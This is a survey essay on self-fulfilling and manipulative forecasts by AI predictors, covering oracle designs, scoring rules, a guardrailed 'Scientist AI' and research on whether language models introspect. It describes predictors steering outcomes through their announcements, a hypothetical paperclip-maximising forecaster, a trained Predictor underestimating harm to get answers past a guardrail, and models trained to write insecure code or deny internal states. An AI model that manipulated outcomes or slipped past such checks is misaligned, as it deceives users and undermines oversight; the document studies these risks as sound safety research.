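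A program can also arrive at 0 without representing anything. Suppose it varies its announcement at random, keeps each one for several years, and returns to the previous one unless the average error has fallen. If it moves from 0.3 to 0.1, the error drops from 0.23 to 0.21 and the program keeps the change. After enough changes, it announces something close to 0. This is level-1 optimization in Byrnes's sense. The outcome depends on whether the process that selects the forecasts responds to the results of announcing them, and self-representation is one way for it to do so.

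Settling at a fixed point is not always good either. If readers react more strongly, so that $f(p) = 0.125 + 0.75p$, refitting converges to 0.5, where the expected error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. Announcing 0 or 1 would halve it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves more generally that methods that look for stable points can converge to the point with the highest loss.

There may also be several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that at least one exists whenever $f$ is continuous. In their example, an AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and savers read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

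$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\left(p - \tfrac{1}{10}\right)\left(p - \tfrac{3}{5}\right)\left(p - \tfrac{9}{10}\right)$$

so the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A program that starts at 0.5 and refits moves to 0.476 and keeps falling towards 0.1. One that starts at 0.7 moves to 0.718 and keeps rising towards 0.9. Both end up accurate, and both have an expected squared error of 0.09, but in one case the bank will probably survive and in the other it will probably fail. The starting forecast made the difference, and nobody chose it for that purpose.

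A commenter on Byrnes's post *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019) expected gradient descent to behave in much this way. Gradient descent adjusts a model towards observed data, so the predictions should settle at whichever fixed point they reach first. The commenter saw no reason for them to settle at the most predictable one.

### Predict-O-Matic

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (Abram Demski, October 2019) is a story about a forecasting machine. Byrnes cites it for the point that a system trained on predictions can, in some circumstances, learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies, and so learn to manipulate the world as well as understand it. When John Maxwell wrote a follow-up, some commenters suggested making the machine self-unaware. Maxwell replied with a second post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), which describes several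 ways the machine could reach a fixed point without any special entry for itself.

One way is for the machine to expect another predictor to be right. Suppose machine A forecasts by drafting a story about the coming week and revising it until it is consistent. A has no information about itself, but its data show that machine B is nearly always accurate. A drafts a story in which B announces a 0.2 probability of a petrol shortage, and works out that the real probability would then be 0.3. That would make B wrong, which is implausible, so A changes B's announcement to 0.3. The real probability then becomes 0.35, and A keeps revising until the announced and real probabilities match at 0.4.

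While writing out the argument in more detail at a commenter's request, Maxwell came to doubt that this would always happen. A change that repairs one part of the story may spoil another, so revising one detail at a time might stop too early. But a story in which B's forecast fulfils itself is still among the most plausible, so a good search method would tend to find it. For example, a method could follow a million drafts at once, each with a different announcement by B, and drop the incoherent ones. The remaining drafts would be those in which B turned out to be right.

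Simulation can have the same effect. No program can simulate its own whole run and then report the result, but Maxwell considers a machine that underestimates its own computing power. It simulates a weaker copy, which simulates a still weaker one, and so on until the innermost copy crashes. The copy just outside then predicts a world in which the machine has announced nothing, and gets 0.2. The next copy predicts a world in which the machine announces 0.2, and gets 0.3. Each further layer has the same effect as one more refit, and after ten layers the result is within 0.001 of 0.4. Each copy only has to predict that people will consult a machine of the kind it simulates, and doesn't need to treat that machine as itself.

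Ordinary use may also be enough. When a forecast no longer fits, operators may ask the same question again. If the machine's data include its last answer and the public's response, each new answer is another step towards a fixed point. Maxwell adds that the machine might predict this process and give the final answer the first time. If the forecast was detailed enough to describe the process, its readers would at least have a chance to avoid an outcome they didn't want.

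Two machines can also lead each other to a fixed point. For example, one announces 0.2, the other reads this and announces 0.3, and the first reads that and announces 0.35. Each machine needs information about the other, but not about itself.

In all these cases, the system arrives at a forecast that is true once people have heard it. Searching for a plausible story can also go wrong in a way that resembles manipulation. *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* describes programmers who ask a system to complete a sentence naming a promising material for solar cells, and then give it articles about whatever material it names. Suppose the system gives pyrite a probability of 0.6 and hematite 0.4. Articles about pyrite are confusing, so a thousand different ones seem equally likely, while articles about hematite are clear enough for the system to narrow them down to ten. The most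 likely single story with pyrite then has a probability of $0.6 \times 0.001 = 0.0006$, and the most likely one with hematite has $0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$. A system that looks for the most probable complete story therefore answers "hematite", because the articles that follow would be easier to predict.

The commenter who discussed gradient descent pointed out that this is a mistake about probability. The thousand stories with pyrite still have a combined probability of 0.6, and a system that sampled its answer from its own distribution would say "pyrite" 60 percent of the time. Byrnes agreed that the reasoning was illogical, but thought that a practical system might well take such shortcuts, as people do. His self-unaware oracle also searched for the most probable scenario, so the same bias toward predictable sequels could have affected it.

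### Guessing what has already happened

In 2021 Byrnes proposed training on postdiction to avoid the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies. Postdiction means guessing something that is already fixed but hidden, such as the answer at the back of a book, rather than something that hasn't happened yet. GPT-3 learned this way, because someone had probably written each hidden word years before the model guessed it.

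Byrnes thinks people also learn mostly in this way. If you open a parcel expecting a book and find a screwdriver, the light from the screwdriver has already reached your eyes by the time you notice the mistake. Learning from a real prediction takes more effort. If you predict at eight o'clock that your train will arrive early and it arrives late, you have to return to your eight o'clock state of mind and ask what you should have concluded from the information you had then.

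A guess can't change a word somebody wrote years ago, so training on postdiction never rewards self-fulfilling guesses. A hardware fault that overwrites the recorded answer would be an exception. The system can still become good at prediction, because patterns that help it guess hidden data also help it guess future data.

Postdiction removes the reward for announcing 0, but it doesn't prevent the loop at the petrol station. Each time the program refits, it learns only from fixed records of past shortages. Its earlier forecasts influenced those shortages, so the count still goes from 0.2 to 0.3 and on towards 0.4.

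Byrnes describes a related problem with a stock ticker. Engineers give a postdictive learner a stream of share prices and other relevant information, secretly watch its internal guesses, and make decisions based on them. Suppose their decisions tend to push prices up, so that the price rises 70 percent of the time after the system guesses a fall and 80 percent of the time after it guesses a rise. Guesses of a fall are then right 30 percent of the time and guesses of a rise 80 percent, so the system gradually stops guessing that prices will fall. Byrnes compares this to a witch who secretly reads a person's mind and acts on their hunches, leaving the person with a badly distorted view of how the world works. He couldn't immediately think of a plausible-sounding catastrophe that might follow, but he thought the practice was probably dangerous.

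He advised against acting on a system's guesses, or at least against doing so without giving the system a record of it. If the data include what the engineers saw and did, the system can learn that prices rise because the engineers intervene. This is almost the opposite of his first proposal in 2019, since here the system goes wrong because it lacks information about its own effects. But it can learn the pattern from the guesses in the record as it would from any other data, without treating them as its own.

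### Keeping the forecaster out of the forecast

To keep a forecast from influencing its own outcome, one can withhold different things from the system. The petrol station example shows what is lost in most of these cases.

If engineers withhold self-knowledge, the system can't reason its way to announcing 0, because that requires an entry for its own announcement. It can still count, and it can still drift by trial and error. Self-knowledge is also hard to withhold. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, Byrnes called removing all information about AI systems and their users from the training data "utterly impossible". He preferred self-unawareness, but hadn't found a way to formalise it. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes agree that an oracle unaware of its own existence would be safer, but warn that it might infer its existence from a fact as simple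 as machines being able to make predictions. They also describe an oracle that has an accurate model of the machine it runs on but doesn't recognise that machine as itself. If it models the machine's forecast in enough detail, it may still solve for a fixed point.

Engineers can instead withhold data about the system's effects. Byrnes suggested choosing all the training data in advance, or resetting the network to an earlier state after each answer, before it sees any data that depend on that answer. He thought some measure of this kind would probably stop a system from learning about its influence from experience, but that stopping it from inferring that influence by abstract reasoning would be much harder. Withholding the data also makes the forecasts less accurate. If the petrol archive ends before the paper's first forecast, the program always announces a 0.2 probability that the station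 will run dry, when the actual probability is 0.3.

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle relies on hiding some of its answers instead. As Rubi and Johannes describe it, the operators choose a small share of the answers at random, keep them secret until the outcome is known, and train the system only on those cases. The oracle learns to answer as though nobody will read its forecast. In the petrol example it forecasts 0.2, which is correct for the weeks when the forecast stays hidden. Unlike a closed archive, it has up-to-date data, but when people do read the forecast, the probability is again 0.3. The answer is useful to anyone who wants to know what will happen if nobody reacts to the forecast.

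The training is slow and expensive because the system learns nothing from most answers. It can also fail when people ask the same question more than once. Suppose the operators hide one answer in a hundred and ask a question ten times in different words. When one of the answers is hidden, they have about a 91 percent chance of reading all nine others ($0.99^9 \approx 0.91$), so the public reacts anyway, and the oracle trains on the results. Two counterfactual oracles can cause the same problem. If OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about the price of semiconductors, each oracle predicts as if its own answer will stay hidden but people will read the other's. As with Maxwell's two machines, at least one oracle will have to revise its answer unless the two answers form a fixed point.

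Maxwell's own remedy was to ask what would happen if people ignored the machine, and any other highly accurate predictor, and took no action. Users considering an action could then ask separately what would follow from it. A commenter suggested combining a system that doesn't model itself with questions about a world that has no such predictors, and the reply was that this could work.

Rubi and Johannes point out that people in a world that merely lacks this oracle have a good reason to build another and ask it the same thing, so the question has to rule out all oracles. But forecasts about a world in which nobody can build an oracle may be of little use in ours. They might still contain useful AI safety research, but they are unlikely to contain a good policy for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. It's also unclear what counts as an oracle, since people produce asset bubbles without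 any machine. Training is also a problem, because nobody has data from a world where oracles are impossible.

A compromise is for the oracle to predict what would happen if a simple program with fixed forecasts replaced it. If the program always announces 0.3, the oracle predicts a shortage with probability 0.35 and stops there. This avoids the search for a fixed point, but somebody has to choose the program, and the result depends on that choice.

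### Paying for honest forecasts

A scoring rule assigns a score to each combination of forecast and outcome. It is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report lowers that expected score. Squared error (with the sign reversed, so that higher is better) and the logarithmic score used to train language models are both strictly proper. But these guarantees assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

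Oesterheld and colleagues show that the guarantee fails without it. For every strictly proper rule, the world can respond to forecasts in a way that gives a dishonest report a higher expected score than the only fixed point. This can happen even when the response dampens the forecast's influence, as it does with petrol buyers. If the response is drawn at random in a suitably smooth way, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. In simulations with the quadratic score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common.

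For events with two possible outcomes, a steeper rule can make the error as small as one likes, provided that the forecast's influence has a known limit. An exponential rule shows how this works in the petrol example. Let $y$ be 1 if the station runs dry and 0 if it doesn't, and let the score be

$$S(p, y) = e^{kp}\,\bigl(1 + k(y - p)\bigr)$$

For a forecaster with no influence this rule is strictly proper for every positive $k$. With $y$ replaced by its expected value $0.2 + 0.5p$, the expected score is highest where

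$$p - f(p) = \frac{0.5}{k}$$

If $k$ is 10, the forecaster announces 0.5, and the real probability is 0.45. If $k$ is 100, the forecaster announces 0.41, and the real probability is 0.405. The larger $k$ narrows the gap but makes the range of scores enormous, since $e^{100}$ is more than $10^{43}$. Such a range would be awkward for paying forecasters in money or training a network on the scores.

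Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no scoring rule can do this for more than two outcomes, so forecasting which of three parties will win an election needs another solution. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a two-outcome model and finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

Another option is to reward stability instead of influence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated refitting, gradient descent on the latest data, low-regret learning and prediction markets all lead to fixed points or close to them. A reader can then rely on the forecast, but this doesn't settle which fixed point the process will reach, which would matter a good deal to the bank's customers. They write that a very capable oracle would ideally not think about how to influence the world at all.

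### A predictor that models its own announcements

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called the Scientist AI. It can model the effects of its own answers in any amount of detail, but its training never rewards it for those effects.

Its central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability of statements given a fixed dataset. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the conclusion a reasoner with unlimited computing power would draw from that dataset and a chosen set of starting probabilities. The dataset separates facts from claims. If a web page asserts that the Earth is flat, the dataset records as fact only that somebody asserted it, and the Predictor separately estimates the probability that the assertion is true. Bengio and colleagues hope that this will keep the system from imitating the goals of the people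 who wrote the texts in the dataset.

The Predictor treats an announced forecast as an intervention, much like turning a dial. It can answer the question "How likely is a shortage if the paper announces 0.2?" with 0.3, and the same question about 0.4 with 0.4. Separate, inspectable code then looks for a forecast $q$ that satisfies

$$q = Q\bigl(y \mid x,\; \text{do}(\text{announce } q)\bigr)$$

where $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate of the probability of $y$ in situation $x$, and "do" marks the intervention. If there are several solutions, as with the bank, the code chooses by an explicit rule, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. If there are none, it can take the one that comes closest. A further check, called the guardrail, withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would increase the risk of a specified harm by too much.

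Training might produce a Predictor that underestimates harm in just the ways needed to get dangerous answers past the guardrail. The main requirement for preventing this is consequence-invariant training, in which nothing rewards, ranks or selects a Predictor because of what happens, or would happen, when people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes, and even saving ten versions of the Predictor and keeping the one whose published forecasts came true most often.

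Bengio and colleagues express this mathematically as a symmetry. If someone relabelled future events without changing the past or any of the starting probabilities, training should proceed in the same way. In one of their examples, a marker moves left or right at each step, and the announced probability of a move to the right influences where it goes. A Predictor that pushed the marker towards a point on the right from both sides would break the symmetry, because swapping left and right would move its target. The symmetry doesn't exclude every kind of steering, though, because a Predictor could push the marker towards the centre without breaking it.

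The safety result concerns harms that need many coordinated errors. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a limit set by the designers. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training increases that share at any level. The probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor at any given step is then at most

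$$C \times R$$

If one in a billion Predictors is dangerous at every level and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the upper bound on the share after training is one in a million. If training can multiply it by a billion, the bound is 1, so every trained Predictor could be dangerous.

To suggest how small $R$ might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require it to misjudge 100 critical replies for each of them. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and a single flaw could easily produce many similar errors at once, so this number illustrates the argument without estimating the risk.

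The proof takes only a few lines if we assume that $C$ exists, and its practical value depends on both $R$ and $C$ being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but concede that nobody can compute either directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors at one level of loss would refute a claim that $R$ is small, but a search that found none wouldn't confirm it. They argue that $C$ is small because, without a signal about consequences, training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. Hubinger's point about simplicity applies here, since training might heavily favour dangerous Predictors if they happened to be simpler than equally accurate safe ones.

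The argument also assumes that the guardrail would be good enough if the Predictor matched the Bayesian posterior exactly, and that nobody chose the data or the starting probabilities to cause harm. It excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and the safety of any agent built around the Predictor. Results observed after release may enter the dataset for a later training run, so old announcements can still influence new forecasts, as they do at the petrol station. Unlike in that case, a Predictor whose records include the announcements could learn how people respond to them. The guarantee covers one Predictor at a time, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether it would hold for several that interact, as Maxwell's two machines do.

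## Whether trained predictors come to identify themselves

In the Scientist AI, separate code puts the system's own announcement into the question, so the Predictor never has to work out which announcements are its own. In October 2019, John Maxwell and several commenters debated whether a predictor like the Predict-O-Matic, the forecasting machine in Demski's parable, would work this out without help.

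In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic (\$100 prize)* (2019), Maxwell argued that machine-learning systems are "Cartesian dualists" about themselves. A learning algorithm that receives data about itself looks for patterns in them, as it would in any other data. Its world model might come to include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, but this entry would work like any other. He expected anything more to require code that singles out the machine in its own model for special treatment, which he called an "ego".

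Maxwell compared this to the mirror test, which tests whether an animal recognises itself in a mirror. He thought that the animals that pass match what they see with a sense of self that evolved for self-preservation. A predictor has no inborn sense of self, so it has nothing to match with the machine in its data.

Maxwell also thought that special treatment would require an extra step at the moment of prediction. His example was a famous stock analyst who is about to write that a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month. The analyst realizes that investors would read the column and sell, making the prediction false, and so looks for a different column that would still be true after publication. A program that only applies a fixed model to fixed data doesn't take this step. Maxwell saw no contradiction in such a program predicting that it won't make the prediction it is making.

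### The argument from simplicity

Evan Hubinger replied that machine learning tends to find simple functions, and that a predictor with an ego would be simpler than one without. Suppose the training data contain so much about the predictor that it has to model itself. Without an ego, its weights hold the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes predictions and once in the part of the world model that describes that machinery. If each copy takes a million bits, using one set of machinery for both purposes saves nearly a million bits. Hubinger equated this sharing with what Maxwell called an ego.

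Maxwell took the argument to be about compressing the data, and answered that a compression program such as zip isn't especially good at compressing its own source code. Hubinger explained that he meant the simplicity of the trained model. GPT-2's programmers specify only the general architecture, and the model learns everything about how to predict during training. Its weights already contain that information, so a separate self-description would repeat it.

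Maxwell then proposed testing whether a network could predict some of its own hidden weights from the others, and said it would do terribly. Hubinger thought this was the wrong task, because a network can use its own predictive process without any information about its weights. He had already pointed out that people have very good models of themselves without having good models of their brains.

Maxwell accepted that a predictor might find itself unusually easy to model, but not that this would lead it to recognise itself. You can assume that an unfamiliar stapler works like other staplers without thinking they are all the same stapler. Hubinger still disagreed when their exchange ended.

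Maxwell seems to be right about the stapler. Shared machinery carries information from the predictor's processing to its model of the oracle in Mexico, but self-identification also requires facts about the oracle to affect the predictor's processing. If the newspapers report that the oracle overestimates rainfall, a predictor that treats the oracle as itself will lower its rainfall forecasts. A predictor that only uses its own machinery to model the oracle may record the fault without changing its forecasts. It could just as easily use the same machinery to model an identical oracle in Oslo. Still, Hubinger's argument explains how a predictor could develop most of what an ego requires without anyone intending it, and the remaining link may be quite small.

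Even an entry with no special status can lead to self-fulfilling forecasts, as in the cases Maxwell described later. One commenter imagined a predictor whose data suggest that the metal box on the user's desk makes self-fulfilling prophecies that maximise the number of paperclips. The user asks how likely it is that some digital records will survive for a hundred years. That depends on how carefully the user protects them, which depends on what the box announces. A lower forecast leads the user to keep more records on paper, which requires more paperclips. The predictor therefore expects the box to announce the lowest probability that would fulfil itself. Since that forecast would come true, the predictor gives it as the correct answer, without ever having to find out that it is the box.

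### Selection by results

Lukas Finnveden argued that training could produce an ego even if an ego isn't simple. He pointed out that gradient descent selects only for good scores, whether or not a model is dualist. If training produced a predictor that could reason correctly about its own announcements and find fixed points, that predictor's forecasts would come true, and training would select for it.

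Maxwell answered that gradient descent reduces error on a given set of situations and outcomes, and takes no account of data that don't exist yet. The set might include some of the predictor's own past failures, but he thought this would be of limited use because the predictor doesn't have its next forecast while it is still computing it.

Finnveden then identified the source of the disagreement. Maxwell was imagining offline learning, in which the data are complete before training starts, while Finnveden was imagining online learning, in which the system makes a forecast, waits for the outcome and learns from the error. Finnveden agreed that an offline predictor would end up "pretty dualistic". Maxwell said the online version sounded more like reinforcement learning. Finnveden replied that people might set up such a system believing they were doing ordinary supervised learning, which fits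 a model to examples with known answers. When he asked whether rewarding correct forecasts would lead to fixed points, Maxwell agreed and said he had been thinking about supervised learning.

But a predictor can also reach a fixed point without an ego, as the program that counted petrol shortages did. Vanessa Kosoy's comment on the same post describes a predictor that announces either A or B on each round. If it announces A, A happens 99 percent of the time, and if it announces B, B always happens. The predictor assumes that its announcements don't affect the outcome, so it estimates how often each outcome occurs and announces A and B at those rates. Each time it refits its estimate to a long run of results, the share of A falls by one hundredth of its value. If A starts at 50 percent, it falls to about 18 percent after a hundred refits, and eventually the predictor announces only B, which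 is a self-fulfilling prophecy.

If Maxwell is right, a trained predictor will store facts about itself like any other facts, and an equally capable system with the same data will predict the predictor's behaviour as well as the predictor itself does. If Hubinger is right, the predictor will predict itself better than such a system can, and will apply what it learns about the machine described in its data to its own work. Finnveden would expect this mainly where training scores outputs by what happens after the system produces them.

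### Language models before and after training as assistants

Large language models are a reasonable test of these expectations. Their intended computation is deterministic once the weights, the input and the decoding rule are fixed, though servers don't always reproduce it exactly. They are trained mostly offline, by predicting the next word in text that people have already written.

Pretraining of this kind alone gives a model no particular reason to connect the word "I" with the computer it runs on. In its data, "I" refers to novelists, patients and customers seeking refunds, and the model has to continue the text of all of them. Developers then train the model further to write the replies of an assistant, which usually has a name and a maker and refers to itself as "I". This may supply something like the sense of self that Maxwell thought a predictor would lack. Developers can also connect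 the assistant to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that its outputs have effects and the results come back to it as input. If they train it on the results as well, they create roughly the conditions that Finnveden described.

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) was an early test of what models know about themselves and their circumstances, using a range of tasks. Assistant models did better on it than the pretrained models they came from, but they did not do better on tests of general knowledge.

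That is good evidence that training as an assistant adds stored facts about the system, but correct answers may show little more. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4o stating that it is GPT-4o from OpenAI. The statement is true, but the model probably got it from its training examples or its prompt. A different model trained on the same examples could produce the same sentence, which would then be false.

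### Can a model predict its own answers?

So that models couldn't pass their test with stored facts alone, Binder and colleagues asked them about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it were told to continue the words "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would continue with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers checked its answer by separately asking it to continue the words.

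Before any special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then trained them on 30,000 of these questions, taken from six datasets, and tested them on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

It might simply have learned its own habits from the examples. To test this, the researchers trained a second model on the same facts about the first:

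| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

The advantage held in both directions, so it can't be due to one model being better at such tasks in general. More data didn't remove it either, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving at 35.2 percent after about 10,000 examples.

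In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about how it would behave. Afterwards, its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time. A stored description of its old behaviour wouldn't have changed like this.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, with the first layers of the network computing that it would write "Fuji" and later layers picking out the second character. This would be the sharing that Hubinger predicted, since the same machinery produces the answer and predicts it. The model avoids the regress of a program that simulates its own whole run, because it only has to compute the first word or two of a different, shorter task. Self-simulation would also explain some of the failures.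 The models couldn't beat the simple guess when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the main character's name in a story, or the length of their own response.

These results are evidence that the first model has access to its internal states, in the modest sense that its answers depend on something the second model couldn't learn from examples. They are weaker evidence of self-identification. The researchers also asked the second model what "you" would do, even though the correct answers described a different model, and it learned to answer many of these questions correctly. A system can therefore answer questions about "you" without the word having any special connection to that system.

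The advantage was also narrow. Llama predicted with 74.5 percent accuracy whether it would change its answer when a user questioned it, but GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behavior slightly better, at 76.5 percent. Training in self-prediction consistently improved performance on only one task in the Situational Awareness Dataset, which was about predicting tokens, and didn't clearly help models coordinate with copies of themselves.

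### A control for similarity

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raised the problem that Llama and GPT-4o may predict each other badly simply because they are different. It would be better evidence of introspection if a model predicted itself better than a nearly identical model could. The researchers tested 21 open models, including some pairs that differed only in their random seed, and did not train them to predict themselves.

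They chose grammar because they could measure a model's actual preference without asking for it. For two sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ that differ only in a point of grammar, the preference is

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives to a sentence. If a model finds "The keys are lost" eight times as probable as "The keys is lost", the difference is $\log 8$, or about 2.1. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured each answer, which gives $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$. If model A has special access to its own probabilities, its $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$ should correlate more closely with its own $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ than with that of a near-twin B.

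Across 294 sentence pairs, the correlation was generally stronger for more similar models, but being the same model gave no detectable extra advantage. The models usually got the grammar right by both methods, so they had understood the questions. Yet the two methods agreed only weakly, at about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models seem to use partly different information when they answer questions about grammar than when they produce sentences.

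*Looking Inward* differs in that Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves. Both results can be right if models have some introspective access that they don't use until they are trained to.

A second line of work concerns temperature, the setting that controls how random each word choice is. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposed a "lightweight" idea of introspection, which doesn't require the model to have any advantage over an observer. Comsa and Shanahan reported a case in which a model wrote a sentence and correctly identified the temperature it had used. But the software usually applies the temperature after the network has calculated its probabilities, so the network has to infer the setting from the text, which puts it in much the same position as an observer. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection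 in AI* (2025) found that models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and that neither did better than a random baseline. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes the reports as following the style of the text, which anyone can read.

Later tests have given conflicting results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Both improved a good deal, but the model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour in related cases more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. But the other models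 all came from different families, so similarity could account for some of this advantage, as Song and colleagues had warned. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access "mixed", which seems fair.

### Describing a habit learned from examples

A model can also describe a habit that nobody has described to it. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code, using examples that didn't describe the behaviour. When asked, the models could say things like "The code I write is insecure".

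Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) to find out how large a change to the model each required. In one, the model learned to prefer a 50 percent chance of a large reward to a smaller guaranteed one, and the researchers then asked whether it preferred risk or safety. In another, it learned to write insecure code. In the third, it learned to play a game in which it leads someone to say a secret word without saying the word itself.

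After a very small adjustment to a single layer, the model described itself correctly in all of the tests about risk, 85 percent of those about code, and 66 or 56 percent of those about the game, depending on the secret word. The researchers also tested the model without changing its weights, by adding one fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the layer's activity. With the best vectors, the rates were 100, 87, 66 and 61 percent.

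A simple explanation is that the same vector changes both the model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour. A vector that favours risk could make the model choose the gamble and also make "risk" a more likely answer to a question about its preferences, without the model needing to examine its own choices. The results fit this explanation. The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions, and using one in place of the other produced a correct self-description only 10 to 22 percent of the time. One might expect more overlap if the model had one general mechanism for examining its own behaviour.

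The experiments therefore support the view that the system stores information about itself, as a disposition that training has written into the weights. They also show that this information can affect the model's statements about itself even when the model has been given no examples of such statements. It is less clear whether the word "I" matters. If the same model also described other programmers' code as insecure, the habit would have spread to the whole topic rather than being specific to the model.

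Most of what models say about themselves may not be specific to them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested twelve models from six laboratories on nine benchmarks and found their self-descriptions generic. It compared them with an outside estimate based on how other models behave, which is harder to beat than chance. More capable models didn't do better. The paper also describes conflicting results on whether models can recognise text they have written. Two earlier studies reported success above chance, but a later test of ten models found that they consistently failed. Other programs can identify with high accuracy which model wrote a text, so the text contains the necessary information, and the models apparently fail to use it.

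### Concepts inserted into a model's activations

In all the tests so far, a model's reports could depend on the text and not on what is happening inside it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) by directly changing a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. He told the model that a researcher might insert "thoughts" into its activations. On some trials he then added a steering vector for a concept such as "bread", and on others he added nothing. The model had to report whether it detected an inserted thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

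Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept on about 20 percent of the trials with an insertion, and almost never reported an insertion when there was none. The prompt was the same in both cases, so someone who read only the prompt couldn't have done this. This is compatible with determinism because the vector is effectively an additional input. In Lindsey's example, the model reports something unusual before it has written anything about the concept, so it can't have noticed the insertion by reading its own output.

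*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 concepts to investigate how Gemma3-27B, an open model, detects a concept inserted into its activity. A feature is a recurring pattern of activity that researchers can measure and change. At one stage of the network, a very large number of features respond to unusual activity in different directions. These features suppress a smaller group of later features, which the researchers call gates, that normally make the model answer "No". When the researchers set the gates to the values they have without an insertion, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Naming the concept depended on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

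The same experiments compared models at different stages of training, which bears directly on the 2019 dispute. The pretrained version of Gemma reported an inserted thought on about 40 percent of trials with an insertion and 42.3 percent of trials without one, so its reports carried no information. OLMo-3.1-32B is useful here because its developers published it at several stages. The table gives the detection rate minus the rate of false alarms, for two of these stages and for new training that the researchers did themselves:

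| Training | Difference |
|---|---|
| Imitation of example answers | −11.5 points |
| Imitation, then comparison of better and worse answers | +9.8 points |
| Comparison of answers applied directly to the pretrained model | +8.4 points |
| Comparison with the better and worse labels shuffled | +0.6 points |

These models gained the ability by learning from comparisons, whatever subject the comparisons covered, and not by predicting the next word or copying an assistant's answers. This fits Maxwell's view of pretraining better than Hubinger's, but only roughly, because the pretrained models may have had some access to their states without tending to report it. The comparisons also didn't score the model on the results of its actions, so they don't test Finnveden's argument.

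Models may also deny access that they have. Training teaches assistants to refuse some requests and often to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activity and used a weaker insertion, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that an insertion affected the probabilities inside Qwen-32B, but in its written answers the model usually denied noticing anything. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Qwen's detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent when the prompt included an accurate explanation of how introspection might work.

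### Detecting an anomaly or observing oneself

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that "my activations were changed" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials in Lindsey's experiment, so its results don't show which of the two the model detects. They added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept but inserted nothing into its activations. A model that monitors its internal states for interference should report it on the trials with an insertion and not on these.

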